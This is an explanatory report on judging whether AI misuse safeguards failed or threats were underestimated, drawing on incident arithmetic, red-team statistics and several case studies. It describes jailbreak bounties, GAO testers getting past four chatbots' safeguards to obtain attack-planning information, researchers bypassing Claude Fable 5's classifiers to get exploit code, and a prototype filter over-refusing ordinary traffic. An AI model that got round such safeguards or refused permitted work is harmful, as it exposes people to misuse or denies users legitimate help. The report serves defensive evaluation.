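# Telling a failed AI safeguard from an underestimated threat

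## Why a count of incidents cannot show whether the safeguard failed

A safeguard is any measure a company takes to reduce harm from an AI system it has deployed. Some safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Others monitor what users and AI agents do, or restrict who may use a new model in its first months. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering the training data, adjusting the model's behaviour in later training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release evaluations that help set the release conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three classes: system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep people who would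 try this from getting access; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the protection working over time.

When harm happens despite a safeguard, either the safeguard worked worse than the company believed or the threat was larger than it had assumed. The difference matters because a filter that has developed a hole needs repair, whereas a filter that works as tested but faces three times the expected attacks may need a second layer behind it. The number of incidents is usually the first figure available, but it depends on the safeguard, the threat and how hard anyone looked for incidents, so it cannot show on its own which explanation is right.

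### Attempts, breaches and incidents

An attempt is one effort to obtain a harmful result, such as a person trying to get help with malware. When the concern is the AI system rather than its user, an attempt is one occasion on which an agent could cause harm unprompted. A breach is an attempt that the safeguard should have stopped but did not. An incident is a recorded breach, or recorded harm where no safeguard applied.

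A safeguard's measured effectiveness depends on what counts as one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A filter's log may instead count each request. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and a person sends 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The filter therefore stops 99% of requests but only about 37% of people who send 100 variations, so an evaluator has to choose one unit before comparing any two figures.

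Threat severity is the harm that would occur with no safeguard: attempts, times the success rate without the safeguard, times the harm per success. Safeguard efficacy is the share of that harm which the safeguard removes:

efficacy = 1 − (harm with the safeguard ÷ harm without it)

The harm with the safeguard and the harm without it both refer to the same period, the same model and the same population of possible attackers. Only one of them can ever be observed, which causes most of the difficulty. A log of blocked requests cannot supply the other, because some of those requests would have caused no harm and some of the blocked people try again.

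Clymer and colleagues consider three worlds: one with no AI assistant, one with an assistant that has no safeguards, and one with an assistant that has them. In each, the risk is the expected number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers are willing to persist. They measure the safeguards' efficacy by comparing the two worlds that contain the assistant. The world without it shows the limit on that efficacy, because people would still cause some of the harm with other tools. If there would be 100 units of harm with an unprotected assistant and 40 with no assistant, no filter on the assistant can be expected to remove more than 60% of the harm.

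### One equation, four unknowns

With these definitions, the number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate without the safeguard × (1 − efficacy) × share of breaches noticed

In symbols, I = A × s × (1 − E) × d. A count of incidents leaves out the harm each one causes, so sixty petty frauds count the same as sixty attacks on hospitals. A filter that stops the clumsy attempts but misses the most harmful ones is therefore less effective at reducing harm than at reducing the number of incidents.

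An evaluator can solve for any one of the other four terms from I and the remaining three, but not from I alone.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks as a similar product, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They criticise AI companies' usual practice of adding safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. They argue that because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it. For their own model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI changes each factor in one attack scenario. The estimates varied much more for the quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for the probabilities of success, partly because a probability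 cannot exceed 1. Still, those quantities are part of threat severity, so an evaluator who treats the threat as known and blames the safeguard for every surprise is relying on some of the least certain estimates in the model.

### Twenty incidents, then sixty

Suppose a company runs a filter against one kind of dangerous request and records 20 incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every attempt would succeed if nothing blocked it, so s = 1. Each of the following histories produces those two counts.

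| What changed | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 2,000 attempts, 99% efficacy: 20 breaches, all noticed | 6,000 attempts, 99% efficacy: 60 breaches, all noticed |
| Weaker filter | 2,000 attempts, 99% efficacy: 20 breaches, all noticed | 2,000 attempts, 97% efficacy: 60 breaches, all noticed |
| Better noticing | 60 breaches, one third noticed | 60 breaches, all noticed |

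If attempts rose, the filter works as well as before and now stops 5,940 attempts a quarter, up from 1,980. If the filter weakened, the threat is unchanged, but either the filter or people's knowledge of how to evade it has changed. If only the detection of breaches improved, perhaps because the company hired more reviewers or a newspaper took an interest, harm did not rise. In that case, the first quarter already had three times as many breaches as the company thought, and the count still doesn't show whether the 60 breaches came from 2,000 attempts at 97% efficacy or from 6,000 at 99%.

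More attempts and lower efficacy together can also produce 60 incidents, as with 3,000 attempts and 98% efficacy. If some unblocked attempts fail, the count also depends on the model's ability. With 6,000 attempts a quarter and 99% efficacy, 60 attempts get past the filter. If a third of those work, there are 20 successes. If an upgrade to the model makes all of them work, there are 60, although neither the filter nor the attackers have changed.

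When a filter's efficacy falls from 99% to 97%, the share of attempts that get through triples, from 1% to 3%. The more effective a filter is, the more a small loss of efficacy multiplies its incident count. To tell a weaker filter from one that faced more attempts, an evaluator therefore needs to measure efficacy to within about a percentage point. This is one reason for red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguard.

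### The share that anyone notices

The share of breaches noticed is the easiest of the four factors to forget. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how incidents reach a public database as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable. Somebody has to recognise an AI failure behind it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, which has to fall within its scope. Biases at these stages multiply. If each of the six stages lets through 80% of cases (an invented figure), the database captures 26% of them. If each stage improves to 90%, the database captures 53%, so the count doubles without any increase in harm.

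Ordinary reporting habits can shape the data in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) includes a conversation with a contributor who stopped looking for further reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out. That affects the number of reports under each incident rather than the number of incidents, but the paper concludes more broadly that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

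The bias has no fixed direction, either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, compares incidents with the growth in AI use and finds two opposite effects: public attention to AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that underreporting probably dominates heavily. Figures that AI companies publish about misuse on their own platforms also depend on how much each company spends on detection, so misuse can appear to rise because a company searches for it more thoroughly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, which distorts comparisons between companies. A company's own detectors also raise false alarms and miss real cases, and an evaluator has to correct for these errors separately.

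### What zero incidents can mean

A company with no recorded incidents may have an excellent safeguard, or nobody may have tried to get past it. Suppose 2,000 people try each quarter and the filter stops 99.99% of them. The expected number of breaches per quarter is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if 20 people try and the filter stops 99%, or if one person tries every fifteen months and there is no filter. If breaches occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of a quarter with no breach is about 82% in each case.

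A quarter with no recorded incidents is fair evidence that the expected number, A × s × (1 − E) × d, is below 3. If it were 3 or more, the count would be zero at most about 5% of the time. The bound this puts on the safeguard's efficacy depends on the other terms. With 2,000 attempts, all capable of success, and every breach noticed, fewer than 0.15% got through, so efficacy is above 99.85%. If the company notices only a tenth of breaches, there could have been 30, and the bound drops to 98.5%. With three attempts, there is no bound on efficacy.

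The delay between a safeguard's failure and the resulting harm makes a period with few incidents even harder to interpret. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden outputs, suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the level they had defined as acceptable, because the misuse projects they model take weeks or months to finish. A company could therefore run a worthless safeguard for most of that time and see few or no incidents. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which is probably too optimistic.

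### How vaccine trials and chemical plants keep the factors apart

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem. The number of vaccinated people who fall ill depends on the vaccine and also on how much disease is going round. They therefore report vaccine efficacy as

VE = 1 − RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of disease among vaccinated people divided by the rate among unvaccinated people. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, show why the amount of disease drops out. The rate of infection is the rate of contacts, c, times the chance that a contact is infectious, P, times the chance that an infectious contact passes on the disease, p. If both groups meet the same number of people and the same share of those people are infectious, then

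VE = 1 − (c × p₁ × P) ÷ (c × p₀ × P) = 1 − p₁ ÷ p₀

with p₁ for vaccinated and p₀ for unvaccinated people. In their example, a trial has 5,000 people in each group, with 100 infections among the unvaccinated and 50 among the vaccinated, so efficacy is 50%. Let three times as much disease circulate and the numbers become roughly 300 and 150. Efficacy is still 50%. Yet infections among the vaccinated have tripled, just as the company's incidents did, and a doctor who followed only the vaccinated group might well decide that the vaccine had stopped working.

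The cancellation depends on equal exposure, which randomisation can provide but which is usually absent otherwise. Even with a comparison group, the measured efficacy can vary with the kind of exposure. Halloran and colleagues describe a whooping cough study from the 1930s in which the vaccine's efficacy was 85% when measured by cases per person-year. Among children exposed at home, 29 of 83 vaccinated children fell ill, compared with 143 of 160 unvaccinated children, an efficacy of 61%. An AI filter might likewise work well against casual attempts and much less well against persistent ones, and a single efficacy figure would hide that difference.

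Process engineers rarely have a comparison group, because companies don't run refineries without relief valves. Instead, they estimate each factor separately and multiply the estimates. Chemical companies developed this method, called layer-of-protection analysis, in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) described it for general use. Before that, according to the book, one person sometimes determined how much protection a plant would get by being loud or persistent.

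The analyst estimates how often an initiating event happens, meaning an error or fault that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it, and multiplies that frequency by each barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the barrier does not work when needed. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses illustrative figures for a fuel depot. Operators fill tanks 50 times a year and line up the wrong tank once in 200 times, which makes 0.25 errors a year. Three barriers can prevent an overflow: a high-level alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic cut-off. Each fails one time in ten.

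0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025 overflows a year, or one in 4,000 years

For an AI system, the initiating events are the attempts, and the probability of failure on demand corresponds to 1 − efficacy.

Chambers's paper warns against a mistake that amounts to underestimating a threat. Five errors can overfill the same tank. An analyst who considers only the worst of them estimates about 6 explosions per million years, after allowing for weather and ignition. Adding up all five gives about 22, even with every barrier performing exactly as specified. The example also shows when failure rates should not be multiplied. The high-level alarm depends on the tank's ordinary gauge, so when the gauge sticks, the alarm fails too, and Chambers does not count it as protection. An AI company that multiplies the failure rate of its model's refusals by the failure rate of its filter assumes that no single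 trick defeats both. Attackers, unlike fuel, also search for ways around the barriers.

### Efficacy for monitoring and for staged release

A filter either blocks a request or lets it through, but monitoring prevents harm only if a person or an automatic system acts on what it finds. Its efficacy is therefore the share of harmful attempts that it detects in time for that action to stop them. Chambers applies the same rule to the second operator, whose check earns credit only if that operator can trigger the cut-off before the tank overflows. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and the company stops half of those before the harm is done, its efficacy is 45%.

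What counts as "in time" depends on the threat. Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer a month to respond, which is enough against a misuse project that takes several months. They note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let a user cause large-scale harm in a few days. The same monitoring system can be highly effective against one threat and almost ineffective against another, such as an agent that does its damage within minutes.

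Staged release means giving a new model to a limited group first and to others later. Its efficacy is the harm avoided by limiting who has access and when, as a share of the harm that immediate open release would have caused over the same period. Suppose open release would bring 2,000 attempts a quarter, and release to vetted customers brings 100. If all attempts succeed and do equal harm, efficacy for that quarter is 95%. In the identity, A should be 2,000, the number of attempts expected without the restriction. An evaluator who used 100 instead would conclude that the threat was small and that there was little harm for the safeguard to prevent.

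The share of attempts avoided also depends on the period measured. If the company opens access to everyone after that first quarter and attempts then run at 2,000 a quarter, it has avoided 1,900 of a possible 8,000 over the year, or 24%. Over two years the figure is 12%. The benefit stays higher only if somebody uses the delay to make later attempts less harmful, for example by repairing software flaws the model would help attackers find. All of these percentages assume that people without access do not turn to another model.

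## Red-team tests and what they show about a safeguard's strength

A red-team test measures a safeguard by controlling everything else that affects the number of incidents in the identity I = A × s × (1 − E) × d. The evaluator sets the number of attempts, A, by deciding how many people attack and for how long. The evaluator also picks tasks that the model can complete when nothing blocks it, which brings s close to 1, so a failed attempt is probably due to the safeguard. Somebody grades every result so that no breach goes unnoticed, which brings d close to 1. The number of breaches then depends almost entirely on the safeguard's efficacy, E.

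If incidents triple, an evaluator can repeat an earlier test to see whether the safeguard has weakened. Suppose skilled testers took 40 hours to get past a filter last year. If equally skilled testers still take 40 hours, the extra incidents probably come from more attempts or better detection. If they now take four hours, the filter has become easier to beat. The comparison works only if the two tests match in their tasks, testers and definition of success, which differ widely across published tests.

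### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends a process that starts well before any testing:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The statement should name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.
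2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence that they are sufficient. This can include red teaming of the whole system or of single parts, runs on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was sufficient at release.
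5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the requirements are met, and ideally shows that reasoning to outsiders.

The institute published a template of questions alongside the paper behind these steps, UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

The first step helps the most in telling a failed safeguard from an underestimated threat, because it records the threat assumptions before anything goes wrong. If a company planned for novices working alone and a skilled group then causes harm, the safeguard may still have met its requirement. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are and are not designed to prevent. A harm of a kind listed as outside the classifiers' purpose would be an incident but not a breach.

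### Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test of classifiers, which here are separate AI models that read requests or answers and block the ones they score as harmful. Anthropic put classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recruited attackers through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

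An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the average answer from a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A universal jailbreak had to reach that level on all ten questions. None of the 113 reports did, although nine reached it on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, the best report succeeded on five questions, and the best tester succeeded on six across all their reports.

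Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and testers' reports to estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They usually cite the cautious figure of over 3,000 hours and warn that self-reported hours may bias the estimate upwards.

The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. Testers got past the safeguard on the hardest question in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. Grading also made the result harder to interpret, because the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the scoring rules and contained less useful help than their scores indicated. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. A later classifier for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but the testers had not attacked that version.

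Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their mean was 50 hours.

The change from none to four does not prove that the classifiers had weakened, because the public challenge had different questions, different attackers and more feedback, any of which could explain the change. On the sixth question, successful testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback, whereas most testers in the first study could resubmit once.

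The successful answers were also incomplete. Summed over the eight questions, their average scores were about 69% of the helpful-only model's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many jailbreaks degrade a model's abilities, but notes that testers moved on as soon as they had passed. On the second question, the successful answers outscored the helpful-only model's, 4.8 to 4.4.

Anthropic tested the degradation more directly in a small trial. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a safeguarded model with an expert's jailbreak built in. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did not differ significantly from the search group. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily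 have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming the same result for other jailbreaks.

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 were smaller than the system that had withstood the first study, and were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. To compare the two systems, the company ran old attacks against both. The new one blocked 98.3% of them and the earlier one 93.1%. The new classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the material in two public question sets, but those sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous information, so a good filter should let some of their questions through.

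### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

By June 2026 the concern covered models' actions as well as their answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to stop it from carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model distinguishes universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones, which work for only one cyber task. The company built its test tasks so that older, weaker Claude models could usually complete them, which keeps s close to 1. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

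| Tester | Target and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards; a few hours, then about two days | Answers to single cyber questions within hours; later some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bug bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
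| Private bug bounty | Fable 5; 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly a similar variant of Opus 4.8; five days adapting one approach, about five on another | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5; up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards; 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Compliance with 0% of harmful single requests |

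The first and last rows cover the same safeguards and the same kind of request. Thirty known techniques all failed, but experts who could adapt to what they saw succeeded within hours. Testing with a fixed list of attacks mainly shows whether the developer has dealt with those attacks.

Participants in the bug bounty also could not use the programming interface that makes heavy automation possible, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could roll back or restart, and it completed 5% of its short tasks. Anthropic does not regard this as a significant weakness, because the tasks were simple and some had legitimate uses.

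The UK institute called its results interim and warned against using its reported hours to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing window. Later that month, during a dispute over export controls, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any provider. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring. By that standard, an evaluator should treat a universal jailbreak that takes experts two weeks quite differently from one that takes an afternoon.

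### Four platforms tested without warning

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested finished products by posing as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO released the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 November.

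GAO counted a test as successful if investigators obtained enough information to plan and carry out an attack, which it checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. All four platforms produced that information in under 12 hours. The safeguards reacted each time by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common methods. Officials from the four companies generally replied that they would continue to improve safety.

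These tests prove that the protection could fail on every platform, but they don't measure how often it fails. GAO's four cases were not repeated trials of one safeguard. If they had been independent random trials, four successes out of four would put the true success rate above about 47%, with 95% confidence. Neither scenario involves the chemical, biological or cyber threats that Anthropic's specialised classifiers target, either. For both reasons, the results don't contradict the low breach counts in the company's own tests.

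### What a test without a breach can rule out

The limit of about 3 expected breaches, which applied to a quarter with no recorded incidents, also applies to a test with no breach. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of producing one, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest plausible p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. The same bound works for hours of effort if breaches occur at a constant rate. With no universal jailbreak found in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spend 100,000 hours could find one about 100 times. They might also find none, because the bound only limits how high the rate is likely to be.

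The Fable 5 public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours, which is consistent with a rate as high as one every 333 hours. Hours are a safer unit here than attempts. The bounty's 100,000 attempts give a far more reassuring upper bound of 0.003% per attempt, but they average 36 seconds each, so many must have been small variations on the same idea rather than independent tests.

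Even hours of testing are not equally informative. If people with no realistic chance of success contributed nine-tenths of the 3,000 hours, the useful total is 300 and the upper bound rises to one find per 100 skilled hours. Finds also differ in importance, since one universal jailbreak posted online can help more attackers than 100 that their finders keep private.

### Time to the first breach

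When some testers succeed, the evaluator can treat their times as medical researchers treat survival times. A tester who breaks the safeguard after 20 hours supplies an event. One who gives up after 10 hours supplies what statisticians call a censored observation: the safeguard lasted at least 10 hours against that person, and nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of testers the safeguard would still be holding off at time t is

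S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all breach times up to t

where dᵢ is the number of breaches at that time and nᵢ the number of testers still trying just before it.

Suppose a red-team test has ten testers. Three give up after 10 hours, one of the remaining seven succeeds at 20, two give up at 30, one of the remaining four succeeds at 40, and the last three stop at 50. The estimated share still unsuccessful at 40 hours is S(40) = 6/7 × 3/4, or about 64%. This means an estimated 36% would have broken through by then if everyone had kept going, although only 20% did. The method assumes that the testers who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who stayed, so 36% is too high if they left because they were making no progress.

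The results of Anthropic's public challenge are hard to interpret without knowing how long the unsuccessful testers kept trying. Anthropic's report gives hours only for the four people who finished, who took 50 hours on average. The other 335 may all have stopped before hour 33, in which case everybody who persisted succeeded. It is also possible that they all carried on past the last success, which would mean only about 1.2% of testers could finish. In the earlier study, 4,720 hours divided among 183 active testers is about 26 hours each, less than the fastest finisher needed in the public challenge, so some of those testers may have stopped too soon.

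### From hours of effort to expected harm

Fifty hours may deter one attacker and hardly bother another. Clymer and colleagues convert such figures into expected harm in several steps.

First, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get them fulfilled, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each tester produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Testers don't lose their accounts, which would interrupt the work. The developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty, which a second team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Combining and extending the curves gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. (This E is a time and has nothing to do with the efficacy E above.)

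Next, experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, the damage per success, D, and how long attackers persist, described by a probability density f(t). They also estimate the chance of success after time t with no AI assistant, p_none(t). With the help of capability tests, they estimate the same chance with an unprotected assistant, p_pre(t), and the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time, Q. The safeguard then delays the attacker's progress:

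p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who would have reached a given chance of success after r/Q weeks now reaches it E(r) weeks later. Some attackers give up before then, and this is where the reduction in harm comes from. In symbols, the risk in each of their three worlds is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the harm the protected assistant adds is R_post − R_none. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, evidently a misprint for p_none.) Efficacy is 1 − R_post ÷ R_pre.

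An invented example illustrates the role of the threat assumptions. With an unprotected assistant, a project has no chance of success before week 4, a 5% chance from week 4 and a 20% chance from week 12. Red-team tests show that evading the safeguard adds eight weeks. Without any assistant, the success rate is 0% for people who persist for 6 weeks, 1% for those who persist for 14 weeks and 2% for those who persist for 24 weeks.

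| | Lower threat | Higher threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 300 |
| Share giving up after 6, 14 and 24 weeks | 80%, 15%, 5% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| Successes a year, no assistant | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Successes a year, unprotected assistant | 8 | 42 |
| Successes a year, protected assistant | 1.75 | 22.5 |
| Efficacy | 78% | 46% |

With the safeguard, the people who give up after 6 weeks never succeed. Those who last 14 weeks get 6 weeks of useful work and have a 5% chance of success, and those who last 24 weeks still have a 20% chance. For the lower threat, that gives 100 × (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20) = 1.75 successes.

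The safeguard is the same in both columns, but the second has almost 13 times as many successes. Part of the increase comes from three times as many attempts, and the rest comes from more persistent attackers. Persistence also lowers measured efficacy, so a fall in efficacy does not prove that the safeguard got worse. If a company had planned for the lower threat and saw 22 successes, a broken safeguard could not fully explain them, because the company would have expected only eight with no safeguard at all.

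The result is just as sensitive to the evasion time. If the safeguard adds fifty hours (a little over one working week) instead of eight weeks, everyone in the example can spare the time and efficacy falls to zero. Real novices would probably need longer than the skilled winners of Anthropic's challenge, and would have to start again whenever the company fixed a vulnerability.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year and attackers who make the same requests in the same order as they would without a safeguard. They argue that developers can choose cautious values, though too much caution would raise false alarms. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defends the approach as a link between test results and decisions about release.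 In May 2025, however, Anthropic wrote that confident figures for the risk of catastrophe were not yet feasible. It set itself a qualitative standard instead, which was to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This standard avoids false precision but gives an evaluator less to check afterwards.

### Testers are not attackers

Red teamers can be stronger than the attackers they stand in for. They know more than a novice, often get feedback on which answers were right, and, in Clymer and colleagues' design, may begin with the easiest requests. These advantages make the safeguard look weaker than it would be against a novice. However, the same test can easily overstate the safeguard's strength against organised criminals.

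How much a red-team test shows also depends on the testers' motives. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers who own shares in the developer gain from failing to break the safeguard, and that others get bored. They propose paying bonuses for successful evasion and dropping contractors who do much worse than their peers. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid up to $26,000, or $520 an hour if a jailbreak took 50 hours to find. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak has little reason to report it if it is worth more on the black market, so the company planned to watch those markets and adjust the payments.

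The number of people searching for jailbreaks is harder to reproduce in a test. A few hundred testers stand in for a public that may include millions of curious users. Most of these users have no wish to cause harm, but some will still share what they find. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. If they were available half the time, that would be evidence that the safeguard was weaker than expected or that far more people were searching, and the company would need to repeat its tests to tell which.

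### Results expire

Developers replace safeguards quickly, so an evaluator investigating an incident has to establish which version was running at the time. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to the 2025 classifiers and reported fresh red teaming through HackerOne and by British and American government testers. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the export-control dispute, it used a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US government's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 introduced the next model on 1 September, twelve weeks after the original launch.

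Repeating old attacks on a new version isn't enough either, because the developer may have trained on them. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-team data, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. That is good evidence that the company can fix vulnerabilities quickly, but it also means that an evaluator who reuses old attacks will overestimate how well the filter handles new ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep testers' attacks out of the training data, except when fixing vulnerabilities as it would in normal operation.

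### When layers fail together

Most systems have several safeguards, and evaluators often test them one at a time. Suppose a model's own refusals miss 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss 0.05%. If they have a correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

with a and b as the two miss rates. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.27%, more than five times as much. If everything that beats the filter also beats the refusals, it is 1%, and the refusals add nothing.

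Sharma and colleagues tested layers of safeguards in combination, on a sample of their testers' prompts. The helpful-only model answered about 16% of the prompts successfully. This figure was probably low because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the safeguards. Training the model to refuse reduced it to 14%, adding a classifier on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier stopped three-quarters of what had passed the first. An evaluator needs this conditional figure, which a separate test of the second classifier on all prompts would not have provided.

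A safeguard with two components may not have two layers of protection. In Fable 5, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. If each catches 95% of the harmful traffic it receives, the system catches about 90%, because the classifier never receives the requests that the detector misses. Two independent filters with the same 95% catch rate would together catch 99.75% if each screened all traffic.

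A safeguard can also fail in the connections between its parts. One tester in the 2025 study appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues traced to a programming error. After the classifier flagged an answer, the error let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) reach the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this, because the classifier had worked correctly.

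## Comparing a breach with what weaker models and existing tools already allow

A red-team test measures how hard it is to get past a safeguard, but not what an attacker gains by doing so. Evaluators call that gain uplift. It depends on what the same person could have done with the other tools available at the time, which form the capability baseline.

Suppose 60 attackers get past a filter in one quarter and 15% of them then succeed, which makes nine successes. (The figures are invented.) With the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filter, 10% of the same people would have succeeded. With the tools of 2023, only 2% would have. The breaches themselves account for

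breaches × (success rate after the breach − success rate with baseline tools) = 60 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 3 successes

Repairing the filter would therefore prevent three successes and leave six if everyone it stopped moved to an open-weight model. A company that trusted its filter and planned for the tools of 2023 would have expected 1.2 successes. Of the 7.8 it did not expect, three come from the failed filter and 4.8 from better tools elsewhere. The company overestimated its safeguard, but underestimating the threat was the larger mistake.

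### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a breach of this kind. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after thousands of hours of red teaming. At the same time, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

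The government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped the model would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed it. If officials could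 not yet tell how much the bypass would help an attacker, stopping access first was the cautious choice.

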